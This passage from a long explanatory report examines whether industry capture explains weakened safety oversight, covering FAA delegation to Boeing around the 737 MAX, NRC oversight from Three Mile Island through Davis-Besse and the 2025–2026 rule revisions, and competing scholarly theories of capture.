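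The special committee asked a range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate instead of amending one from 1967, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane told the Senate that this answer was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features such as better systems for alerting the crew. The special committee did recommend that officials look harder at how a change interacts with the rest of the plane and how several changes add up. It described its approach as collaborative, with a mandate to collect information and "not find fault", so it was better placed to describe how certification was meant to work than to discover what Boeing's representatives had kept from the FAA.

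### The 2020 law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. It reversed part of the shift toward company control:

- The FAA must approve the individual members of ODA units and assign its own safety advisers to communicate with them directly, as it had done with the old designees.
- It may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as how fast a pilot reacts.
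- It must review whether it has enough technical staff, and survey its safety culture every year.
- Manufacturers must adopt formal systems for managing safety, and their employees gain federal whistleblower protection.

A year later, the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff found that the FAA had missed a September 2021 deadline for the staffing review and that its Boeing office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers, hardly any improvement. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's February 2021 report, but two were still open in June 2026. One of these was to update the rule on amended type certificates so that it dealt properly with new technology in old designs. That rule had helped Boeing introduce MCAS as a small change to a familiar plane.

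### A blowout and a delayed return

After the crashes, the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, the last step in the process. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing's unit kept its other functions, but in May 2022 the FAA renewed its authorisation for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, who managed the FAA office overseeing Boeing, wrote that before the next renewal the agency would need to see improvements, including in the unit's independence and in protecting its members from interference.

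According to a letter by Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), FAA oversight officials asked their superiors in August 2023 to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, citing steady improvement in quality, but the inspector general later found that the FAA's own data pointed to a decline. Cantwell adds that a supplier shipped Boeing a fuselage with damaged rivets that same month. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel blew off the plane with that fuselage during an Alaska Airlines flight on 5 January 2024. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

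The FAA itself was issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines plane in 2023, but its final check did not catch the missing bolts, which were hidden behind the cabin wall. This lends some support to the FAA's later argument that its inspectors would be more useful earlier in production. It doesn't excuse the August 2023 request, however, because officials had misread their evidence.

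After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. In February 2024 the expert panel that Congress had ordered published its review of ODA, which made 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. Cantwell quotes its finding that Boeing's system "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur" against members of its ODA unit. By September the FAA had agreed to all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In October the inspector general noted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA, and urged the agency to set measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it got any authority back. The FAA promised to set them by 30 September 2025.

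In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from 1 June. From 29 September, a day before the deadline for the criteria, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes on alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said it had thoroughly reviewed production quality, but its announcement listed no measurable criteria. AP's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025) reports that in September the FAA was also seeking $3.1 million in fines from Boeing for safety violations, some connected with the blowout.

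### What happened in 2026

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in February that Boeing was making significant progress but had more to do before it could take full responsibility for the final checks, according to Bloomberg (2026). On 17 July the agency announced that Boeing would regain that responsibility for all MAX and 787 planes from 20 July. The FAA (2026) explained that its inspectors and Boeing had issued the certificates in alternating weeks for eight months, and that it had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks.

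This was a better basis for a decision than officials had in 2023, because it compared two sets of inspectors working on the same production lines in the same period. If Boeing's people had been missing or ignoring faults, they should have recorded unusually few in their weeks. But everyone at Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so its representatives had good reason to be careful and its managers had good reason not to interfere. The comparison can't show how they will behave once it has ended. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures for the faults either side found.

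Over the same period, the FAA was also relaxing its other main restriction, the production limit for the MAX. It had raised the limit in stages to 47 planes a month by the summer, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Faster production puts more pressure on the people who do the final checks, and those people work for Boeing again.

Airworthiness certificates concern how well Boeing builds each plane, whereas MCAS was a failure in approving a design. The 2020 law still applies to design approval, and the FAA appears to be doing more of that work itself. When it certified the smallest MAX, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026, the FAA said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice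 system. The review took almost a decade, compared with five years for the first MAX. The largest version, the 737-10, followed in October after years of delay, as Holloway (2026) reported in *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*.

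## Did nuclear oversight weaken after Three Mile Island?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its own staff to review reactor designs and inspect plants, so it has no equivalent of Boeing's ODA unit, but its staff depend heavily on the companies' records. The agency became much stricter after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, then began to ease off in the late 1990s. Some critics call this decay, while the industry and many politicians see it as a needed correction because they think the NRC had become too strict.

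### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979, nearly five years after the NRC had opened as a separate safety agency, and found that the promoters' outlook had survived the separation. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, quote its complaint that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" remained in key offices. (The AEC was the Atomic Energy Commission.)

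To get a licence, a company had to analyse only accidents in which a single system failed. At Three Mile Island, several things went wrong together. A relief valve stuck open, the control panel confused the operators, and they cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official NRC history, explains that regulators and companies had expected a serious loss of cooling water to begin with a break in a large pipe.

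The NRC could also license a plant while safety questions were still open. If a problem affected several plants, officials could label it "generic", which meant no single applicant had to solve it before getting a licence. The Three Mile Island reactor that melted still had unresolved safety questions 13 months after it received its licence.

Inspectors often failed to make their own checks, and many did not know exactly what their manual required because it was so long. The NRC rarely used its limited power to impose fines. Nobody systematically searched the plants' incident reports for warning signs, so the agency had not passed on news of similar malfunctions elsewhere.

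The Kemeny Commission noted that earlier studies had criticised the NRC with little effect. It wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. The NRC kept its five-member commission, but much else changed.

### Resident inspectors and INPO

The Atomic Energy Commission had tried stationing inspectors permanently at two plants, and the NRC had begun to expand the scheme in 1977. After the accident, the NRC put at least two resident inspectors at every site. The hours inspectors spent checking on companies had doubled by the early 1980s. The NRC also set stricter standards for training operators, required evacuation plans within ten miles of each plant, and opened an office to study operating data from all plants. According to Longstreth and colleagues, it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

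The industry also began to police itself. In 1979 the companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO's teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, evaluate each plant, and INPO privately tells chief executives how their plants rate. A poor rating can raise a company's insurance costs.

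INPO does not publish these evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. INPO may also need the backing of a strong regulator to be effective. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. Then, in 1987, the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

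### The industry's complaints and the 1998 budget threat

Plant operators soon objected to the NRC's new strictness. In a 1981 survey, they said that constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. In a 1994 study, the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that the NRC's official rules ensured safety but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41% reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests.

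The industry had commissioned that study, but people inside the NRC partly agreed with it. The agency's inspector general reported in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues. Ivan Selin, who chaired the NRC until that year, said the agency had contributed to rising costs and should look for places where it "may inadvertently cause more costs than justified by health and safety".

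Meanwhile, events at the Millstone plant in Connecticut pushed the NRC to be stricter. Employees said that the owner had harassed or dismissed people who raised safety problems. They also revealed that for years the owner had moved one reactor's entire core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the rules allowed only a third. The NRC had known about this. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and the commission later required its own formal vote before Millstone's three reactors could restart. Yet an internal task force judged that the refuelling practice had little safety significance.

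By 1997, GAO, Congress's auditor, had faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants, while the NRC's own inspector general had faulted it for strictly enforcing rules that had little to do with safety.

Congress favored flexibility. In July 1998, after the head of the industry's trade association testified that reform had failed for nearly twenty years, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its regulation on risk. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chair at the time, replied that it already did. Her claim had some basis, since a 1995 policy had encouraged officials to use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely combinations of equipment failure and human error are to damage a reactor's core. In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades problems by their importance to safety and matches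 the agency's response to the grade.

The industry praised the new process, and so did a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticised the NRC. His approval is evidence that the change was not just a favour to the industry. But grading problems by risk works only if officials recognise the serious ones, and at the time they were overlooking a serious problem in Ohio.

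### Davis-Besse

The reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant had a steel lid six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles passed through the lid and housed the mechanisms that moved the control rods. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape.

After a plant in South Carolina found cracked nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why waiting would be safe. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

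The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect a leak. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three of them had cracks running around the tube. In September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were using to judge a delay, and they later decided it probably failed the fifth too. On 21 November the commissioners received a draft order to shut the plant down.

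About a week later, NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what might persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day the company offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called these measures "window dressing". Others thought an operator dedicated to emergency cooling would reduce the risk significantly. The NRC accepted the deal and never issued the order, but it later learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

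The NRC also had a risk estimate, which it built up in three steps:

1. The chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of cooling water was about 1 in 50 a year.
2. If that happened, the chance of damage to the core was about 1 in 370, a figure that FirstEnergy supplied.
3. Multiplying the two gave about 1 in 18,500 a year, which the NRC converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for seven extra weeks of operation.

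GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, found that the estimate was too low, and that even this low estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. They believed a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the number was of questionable value.

On 7 March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten through the steel down to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

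The corrosion had probably taken several years, and inspectors had seen signs of it. During a refuelling stop in 2000, a resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid. Acid deposits were also clogging the plant's air monitors. But nobody had taught the inspectors what such signs could mean. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

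Some of this was simply a weakening of oversight. In 1999 the NRC abolished the office it had created after Three Mile Island to learn from operating experience. In 2000, as it adopted the new oversight process, it dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion controls. Inspectors had rarely used the procedure because they had higher priorities.

### The inspector general's finding and the NRC's reply

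In December 2002 the inspector general reported that the NRC had delayed the shutdown "in large part" because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. He added that the decision fit one of the NRC's official goals, to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. At Davis-Besse, the only way to prove that a nozzle was leaking was to shut the reactor down and look.

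Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for all five commissioners that most of these findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He made several arguments:

- The NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and the expert staff had agreed unanimously that nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February.
- The request for inspections had always allowed a company to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not.
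- Nobody knew about the corrosion when the staff made the decision, so it was unfair to judge them by it.

Meserve did concede that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's safety measures.

Each side claimed that the nozzle inspection had proved it right. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argued that the inspection had found the cracks and leaks the staff had feared. Meserve pointed out that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted when they agreed to wait.

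GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim about FirstEnergy's finances. The agency kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it did not give FirstEnergy a written explanation until a year later. Capture is therefore unproven in this case. The failure to notice the corrosion is much better documented, and the NRC hardly disputed it. In January 2004, Collins agreed on behalf of the staff that the agency needed to get better at finding such problems (*Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, 2004).

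### Problems that stayed open

The NRC had known for more than twenty years that the alloy in Davis-Besse's nozzles could crack, but it considered the danger low because the cracks grew slowly. France required extensive inspections and began replacing lids, and Japan replaced the most vulnerable ones before finding any cracks. In 1993 NRC staff thought it would be prudent for American plants to detect smaller leaks, but the agency did not require it. The limit for leaks from an unknown source, set in 1973, was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the cavity was about a fortieth of that limit.

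Critics cite other long delays. In 1996 the NRC opened a formal inquiry into whether debris from an accident could clog the filters through which a reactor recirculates its emergency cooling water. More than twenty years later, some plants still had not completed their answers.

Fire protection has a similar history. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to cable insulation. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC issued detailed fire rules in 1980, but many plants went on relying on exemptions, or on workers who would operate equipment by hand if a fire destroyed its cables. In 2004 the agency offered a risk-based alternative and held back from penalising some violations while plants made the change. It did so because many of the plants predated the rules and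 rerouting their cables would have been expensive, but it let violations of its own rules persist for decades.

After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns in Japan, the NRC ordered plants to keep extra pumps and generators that could cool a reactor if normal power failed. Its staff also recommended filters for the emergency vents on reactors like Fukushima's, but the commissioners did not require them. The filters would have cost more than the safety benefit the staff could quantify. In January 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to drop part of a proposed rule requiring plants to prepare for the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had shown to be possible. The majority thought the NRC was already dealing with those hazards plant by plant. That may have been enough, but it is easier to relax plant-by-plant requirements without anyone noticing than to relax a rule.

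### The case that the NRC was too strict

Longstreth and colleagues, who want more nuclear power, compare two reactors at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. The first received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its permit in 1974 and its licence thirteen years later. Walker and Wellock compare Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which took four years from application to licence and cost about $39 million to build, with Seabrook in New Hampshire, which took 17 years and cost over $6 billion. Seabrook cost about 23 times as much per unit of generating capacity, without adjusting for inflation.

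The NRC was responsible for only part of this. Construction costs had started to rise sharply before the accident, and American companies ordered no new reactors after 1978. Seabrook's licence was late partly because Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. A more willing regulator did not produce a boom later, either. The NRC expanded its staff by about a third between 2005 and 2010 because it expected many applications, and companies applied to build 28 reactors. Most of the plans collapsed as a recession reduced demand for electricity and shale gas made it cheap.

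Individual requirements provide better evidence of excessive regulation. In 1997 the commissioners made Westinghouse add a water-spray system to a new reactor design, although risk assessments indicated that the design was safe enough without one. Such a backup can guard against mistakes in the assessments, but a regulator that always relies on this argument will never find a safety system unnecessary.

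Overly strict nuclear regulation can also cause deaths from air pollution if it leads people to burn more coal. A fair estimate of the public interest would have to count those deaths as well as the risk of a meltdown.

### Could both criticisms be right?

The lack of another meltdown in the United States is weak evidence about whether oversight weakened. When judging changes to a plant, the NRC aims to keep the risk of core damage at no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. If about 100 reactors had run at exactly that level since 1979, the chance of no further core damage by 2026 would have been roughly 62%. At three times the risk, the chance would still have been about 24%.

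Examining the NRC's tasks one by one would be more useful. For a disputed rule, analysts could compare the cost with the reduction in risk. They should use a range of risk estimates, because the agency's own figures for the chance of a core melting have sometimes been uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. If a rule looked too expensive even under the most pessimistic risk estimate, the industry's complaint would be justified. To test for laxity, independent engineers could reinspect a sample of plants that the NRC rated highly and count the serious faults it had missed. Investigators could also check how long known hazards went unresolved, and whether regulators abroad dealt with the same ones sooner. For licensing, they would need to separate the time the NRC spent reviewing an application from the time the company spent answering questions or revising its design.

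The existing record suggests both criticisms are right about different tasks. In the 1990s inspectors often made demands that went beyond the rules but rarely carried out the inspections meant to check how plants controlled corrosion. An agency that doesn't know which problems matter can both waste effort on minor violations and miss a major one. Gordon and Hafer also found that the NRC monitored bigger political spenders less, which is some evidence that it treated companies unequally.

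### New instructions from Congress and the president

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to make licensing more efficient, charge developers of advanced reactors lower fees, and revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, says the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies". This moves the NRC part of the way back toward the Atomic Energy Commission's old duty to encourage the industry.

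President Donald Trump went further in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their rules to the White House for review. In a second order, on 23 May, he accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and of ignoring the risks of other energy sources. The agency's inspector general set out the second order's main requirements in *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The NRC had 18 months to revise its regulations wholesale, working with the White House budget office and DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. It had to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and enforce them by capping its hourly fees. It also had to cut its staff, though the order allowed for more people in some areas, such as licensing new reactors.

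In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. The law that created the NRC names only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner. The White House said that organisations work better when their leaders share the same goals. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear energy, warned that dismissing Hanson and placing DOGE staff at the agency could undermine public support for nuclear energy. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the NRC, thought the May order complemented the ADVANCE Act by setting clear deadlines.

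Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chairman, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising electricity demand requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Reviewers can be both quick and independent if they remain free to refuse an application. However, commissioners who have watched the president dismiss a colleague may be less willing to refuse one, and outsiders would find that reluctance hard to detect. Elected politicians gave all of these instructions openly, so political direction may explain them better than capture does.

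### Rewriting the rules

The revision includes 27 separate rulemakings covering 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal, which Patel (2026) described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, is 553 pages long.

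Some of the changes have support from people with no obvious wish to weaken the NRC. By law, a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the agency on reactor hazards, and it has had to review even applications for familiar designs. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the panel's reviews on new designs and important safety issues. The panel's chairman endorsed the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The panel has been most useful on unfamiliar designs. In 1956 it warned that there was too little information to show that a novel reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission approved construction anyway, and some of the reactor's fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped.

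Other changes speed up licensing. A rule completed in October 2026 lets companies support an application with evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorised, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. This avoids repeating work, but NRC approval will be weaker evidence of safety if the agency's staff accept either department's conclusions without checking them. Another October rule is meant to settle most legal challenges to a licence in about a year.

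The proposed radiation rule has drawn stronger criticism. Companies must currently keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The NRC wants to replace this duty with fixed thresholds and let companies average some workers' doses over several years. Supporters argue that reducing tiny doses costs more than the harm it prevents, and radiation experts disagree about whether such doses do any harm. Murray and Kaptur asked the agency for the scientific basis for the change and its analysis of how workers would be affected.

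The NRC has also reset its inspection programme, after the May 2025 order called for a less burdensome one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) examines in detail a related decision to let certain plants test some important valves every six years instead of every two. These valves keep high-pressure water from the reactor out of pipes that could burst. The inspector general found no immediate safety problem and did not substantiate a claim that the NRC had abandoned its risk goal. But the NRC had not properly explained why it was departing from a position it had held for decades, and it had not questioned the lack of risk information in the application. The failure to question the missing risk information is serious because the NRC justifies looser rules by their low risk.

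The inspector general was less worried about the expiry dates the NRC has added to some regulations, because officials can extend any rule that is still needed. So far, his office has found no rule whose expiry seems likely to do much harm.

Even some advocates of nuclear power think the changes are too broad. Longstreth and colleagues favour cheaper licensing and fewer hearings, but they warn that constant restructuring can slow an agency and that a loss of public confidence could hurt the industry. Staffing is also uncertain. The NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors, and in September 2026 GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on it to improve how it assesses its workforce needs.

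Murray and Kaptur also asked the NRC what decline in safety would lead it to restore a rule it had removed, and what data it would use to measure that decline. Unless the NRC decides this in advance, officials could treat each new fault as an isolated case, much as they treated the rust at Davis-Besse.

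## Is industry capture the right explanation?

Oversight of offshore drilling, aircraft and nuclear plants has at times loosened in ways that companies wanted. Industry capture would explain this, but so would several other causes. The agency may have had conflicting duties. Elected officials may have ordered the change, or the public may have cared more about cheap energy or quick approvals than about safety. The agency's budget may not have kept up with its workload, or the technology may have advanced beyond what officials understood. These causes can operate together, so it helps to ask what each one predicts and where it fails.

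| Explanation | What it predicts | A fact that fits | A fact that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The industry pushed for a change, got it, and the public lost | Oil companies resisted compulsory safety cases | Nobody has proved that the owner's finances decided the Davis-Besse delay |
| Conflicting duties | The other duty thrives at the expense of safety | MMS managers pressed scientists not to delay lease sales | The FAA delegated more after it lost its duty to promote aviation |
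| Elected officials | Changes follow laws, orders and elections | The well-control rule changed under three presidents | MMS engineers let companies postpone safety tests without any such order |
| Public preferences | Oversight follows public opinion | Before the Gulf spill, polls favoured growth over the environment | Few people had a view on who should check flight software |
| Budgets | Overstretched staff make fewer checks | Gulf inspectors had over ten times as many facilities each as Pacific ones | Some Gulf operators had special arrangements for advance notice |
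| Technology | Mistakes cluster around new equipment | Deepwater wells were new to the MMS | The NRC had known for decades that the Davis-Besse alloy could crack |

### Conflicting duties

When Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS), he said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tested this explanation on US agencies in general and then on the MMS.

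For the general test, Carrigan used the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Regulators that also had other duties met their goals less often, and he attributes part of the gap to unclear priorities. The scores are an imperfect measure, since agencies with more conservative leanings tended to get higher ones. But the result gives some support to people who distrust giving regulators other duties.

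The MMS fits the theory badly, at least where revenue is concerned. Congress complained mostly about the agency's royalty collection. If collecting royalties had undermined safety regulation, the collection should have gone well and the complaints should have been about safety. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's view that, if anything, regulation hindered revenue collection, because the offshore staff were poor at passing on production data.

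Critics also pointed to a decision by Congress in the late 1990s that let the offshore staff keep part of an increase in the rents companies paid on leases not yet producing oil. Carrigan replies that the arrangement should have made officials stricter, because a lease stopped bringing in rent once it began producing. An agency that wanted the rent would have refused permits. Congress also fixed in advance how much the agency could keep, so individual decisions made little difference to the amount.

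The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss, since the same offices handled both. But a conflict between two duties doesn't explain why officials favored one over the other. They could have neglected leasing to concentrate on safety, and Carrigan thinks the reason they didn't lies outside the agency.

### What Congress and the public wanted

As an alternative to capture, Carrigan (2014) argues in *Captured by Disaster?* that from the mid-1990s Congress, presidents of both parties and much of the public wanted more offshore oil, and the MMS did what they wanted. Carrigan grants that at first glance the agency looks like perhaps the clearest recent case of capture. *Regulatory Blowout* (Center for Progressive Reform, 2010) had argued that the MMS came to see the industry as its constituency.

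His evidence includes budgets. After inflation, spending on offshore regulation fell by about 2% a year from 1983 to 1996, while spending on leasing and environmental work fell by almost 6%. From 1996 to 2009, spending on regulation grew by 2.3% a year, and spending on leasing and environmental work by 3.7%. So Congress protected regulation when making cuts, but favoured leasing once there was more money.

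Some instructions were more direct, such as a 2006 law that gave the MMS one year to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease, most of which had been off limits. President Obama announced a further expansion of offshore exploration a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Public opinion had moved the same way. In 1990 Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 more preferred growth than environmental protection.

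Carrigan argues that politics even helped create the agency's trust in big oil companies. After the Exxon Valdez spill, President George H. W. Bush closed large areas to drilling, which encouraged the major companies to look abroad and sell their older Gulf leases to small firms. Between 1985 and 1992, the number of operators in the Gulf rose from 64 to 133. With its staff shrinking, the MMS concentrated on the newcomers, which many observers considered more dangerous. A study the agency commissioned in 1998 found no evidence that they were.

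Carrigan thinks a regulator devoted to the public might have made the same choice, since the MMS had long experience with the major companies and they seemed to have a good safety record. The MMS also had political encouragement. In 1997 it won an award from the vice president's office, partly for its efforts to become "customer focused".

Carrigan argues that a much stricter MMS would have had to defy Congress, the White House, the industry and public opinion, and that critics might then have called it a rogue agency. He doesn't claim that the MMS regulated well, and he accepts that some officials may have compromised their duty.

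This account explains the rush to lease better than it explains the weak inspections. The 1978 law still required yearly inspections of every facility, which the Gulf offices were not doing. Engineers also approved exceptions without the required justification, which Congress had not asked them to do. The polls are a poor guide to what people wanted from inspectors, because someone can want both more drilling and strict safety checks.

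### Who shapes the politics?

Even if the MMS followed the wishes of politicians and voters, the industry may have shaped those wishes. Shapiro, a law professor, offers the best answer to Carrigan in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), though he did not write it as a reply. He argues that an industry can capture an agency without approaching its staff, by shaping the law that sets the agency's duties, supporting cuts to its budget, or persuading the public that regulation is unnecessary. On this view, Congress built some of the MMS's failure into the agency's mandate by making it responsible for both promoting and policing drilling.

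Industry can also dominate the information officials receive. Shapiro cites a study of 39 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on air pollution. Before proposing a rule, the agency had on average 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. When it later changed a rule on a significant issue, the change weakened the rule 83% of the time. However, Shapiro acknowledges that other studies found no clear evidence that industry benefited from taking part so heavily.

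Shapiro's broadest claim is that funders can change how people think about markets and government by promoting their own policy ideas, which he calls "deep capture," a borrowed term. By one estimate, conservative foundations and other funders spent more than $1 billion on this promotion in the 1990s.

The spending is real, but it doesn't show how many minds it changed. People can dislike high fuel prices without the industry persuading them to. Treating majority support for drilling as a sign of capture also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because no poll could then count against it. A convincing case needs a documented link between what an industry did and what politicians then decided.

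The 2018 law that required the FAA to delegate more work comes close to industry capture. Boeing and two trade associations lobbied for the changes, and legislators drew on a report about regulation that Boeing had written, according to a *New York Times* investigation by Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles that is summarised in *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*. The lobbyists helped persuade Senator Maria Cantwell, whose state is home to Boeing's main factories, to introduce language that made the FAA give up control of much of the certification process. Cantwell later became a prominent critic of the FAA's leniency toward Boeing. A former FAA lawyer said that the act "mandated regulatory capture".

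So elected officials gave the order, and the industry helped write it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of deliberate industry action is much stronger here than at Davis-Besse. Harm to the public is harder to show, because the FAA had certified the 737 MAX before the law passed and Congress reversed part of the policy two years later.

Shapiro would ask for less proof. He proposes presuming capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies its industry favours, and letting the agency defend its choices. This would help a legislator who can't wait for incriminating letters to surface, but it could also wrongly label sensible decisions as capture. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes one such case. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars later saw this as a favour to existing stations.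 Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for that. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, partly because it kept costs down.

### Money and knowledge

Carrigan's budget figures also support the simpler explanation that the MMS was short of money. Its regulatory budget fell until 1996 and then rose, so it had about as much to spend on offshore regulation in 2009 as in 1983, but the work had become much harder. The average depth of water at the Gulf's producing oil wells grew by less than four feet a month in the five years before Congress waived royalties on deepwater leases in 1995, and by almost 18 feet a month in the next five.

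The contrast between the Gulf and the better-staffed Pacific region is the best evidence that staffing mattered. The comparison isn't perfect, because most of the Californian coast was closed to new leasing and officials there had less new drilling to oversee.

Shapiro would count budget cuts as a means of capture when an industry's allies in Congress support them. That may be right for some agencies. But until 1996 Congress cut the MMS's budget for leasing more deeply than its budget for regulation, which oil companies seem unlikely to have sought.

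In the early 1990s, nobody in government or industry knew much about deepwater drilling, so the MMS joined a research project in which 16 oil companies and 40 suppliers were developing equipment for it. This was a reasonable way to learn, but it left officials dependent on the companies they were supposed to check. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty suggesting that such dependence is sometimes the best choice when the alternatives are to ban an activity or leave it unregulated.

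Ignorance is a weaker excuse in the other two cases. Boeing had evidence that its flight-control software was dangerous but didn't pass it on to the FAA, and an NRC inspector saw the rust at Davis-Besse but didn't realise what it meant.

### When close relations help

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, objects that calling an agency captured tends to end the discussion too early. A close relationship with industry can improve regulation, because companies know things officials don't and are more willing to share them with a friendly regulator.

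Since 1975 the FAA has let airlines and their employees report safety problems in exchange for a promise not to punish them, with exceptions for crimes and some other cases. Between 1990 and 2009 it made agreements with 73 airlines, and one researcher estimated that the programmes had produced about 900,000 reports. The FAA learned about problems it could not have discovered otherwise, even if a cynic could say that airlines were escaping penalties for breaking the rules. Fatal accidents also became much rarer, although Reiss concedes that many other things contributed to this.

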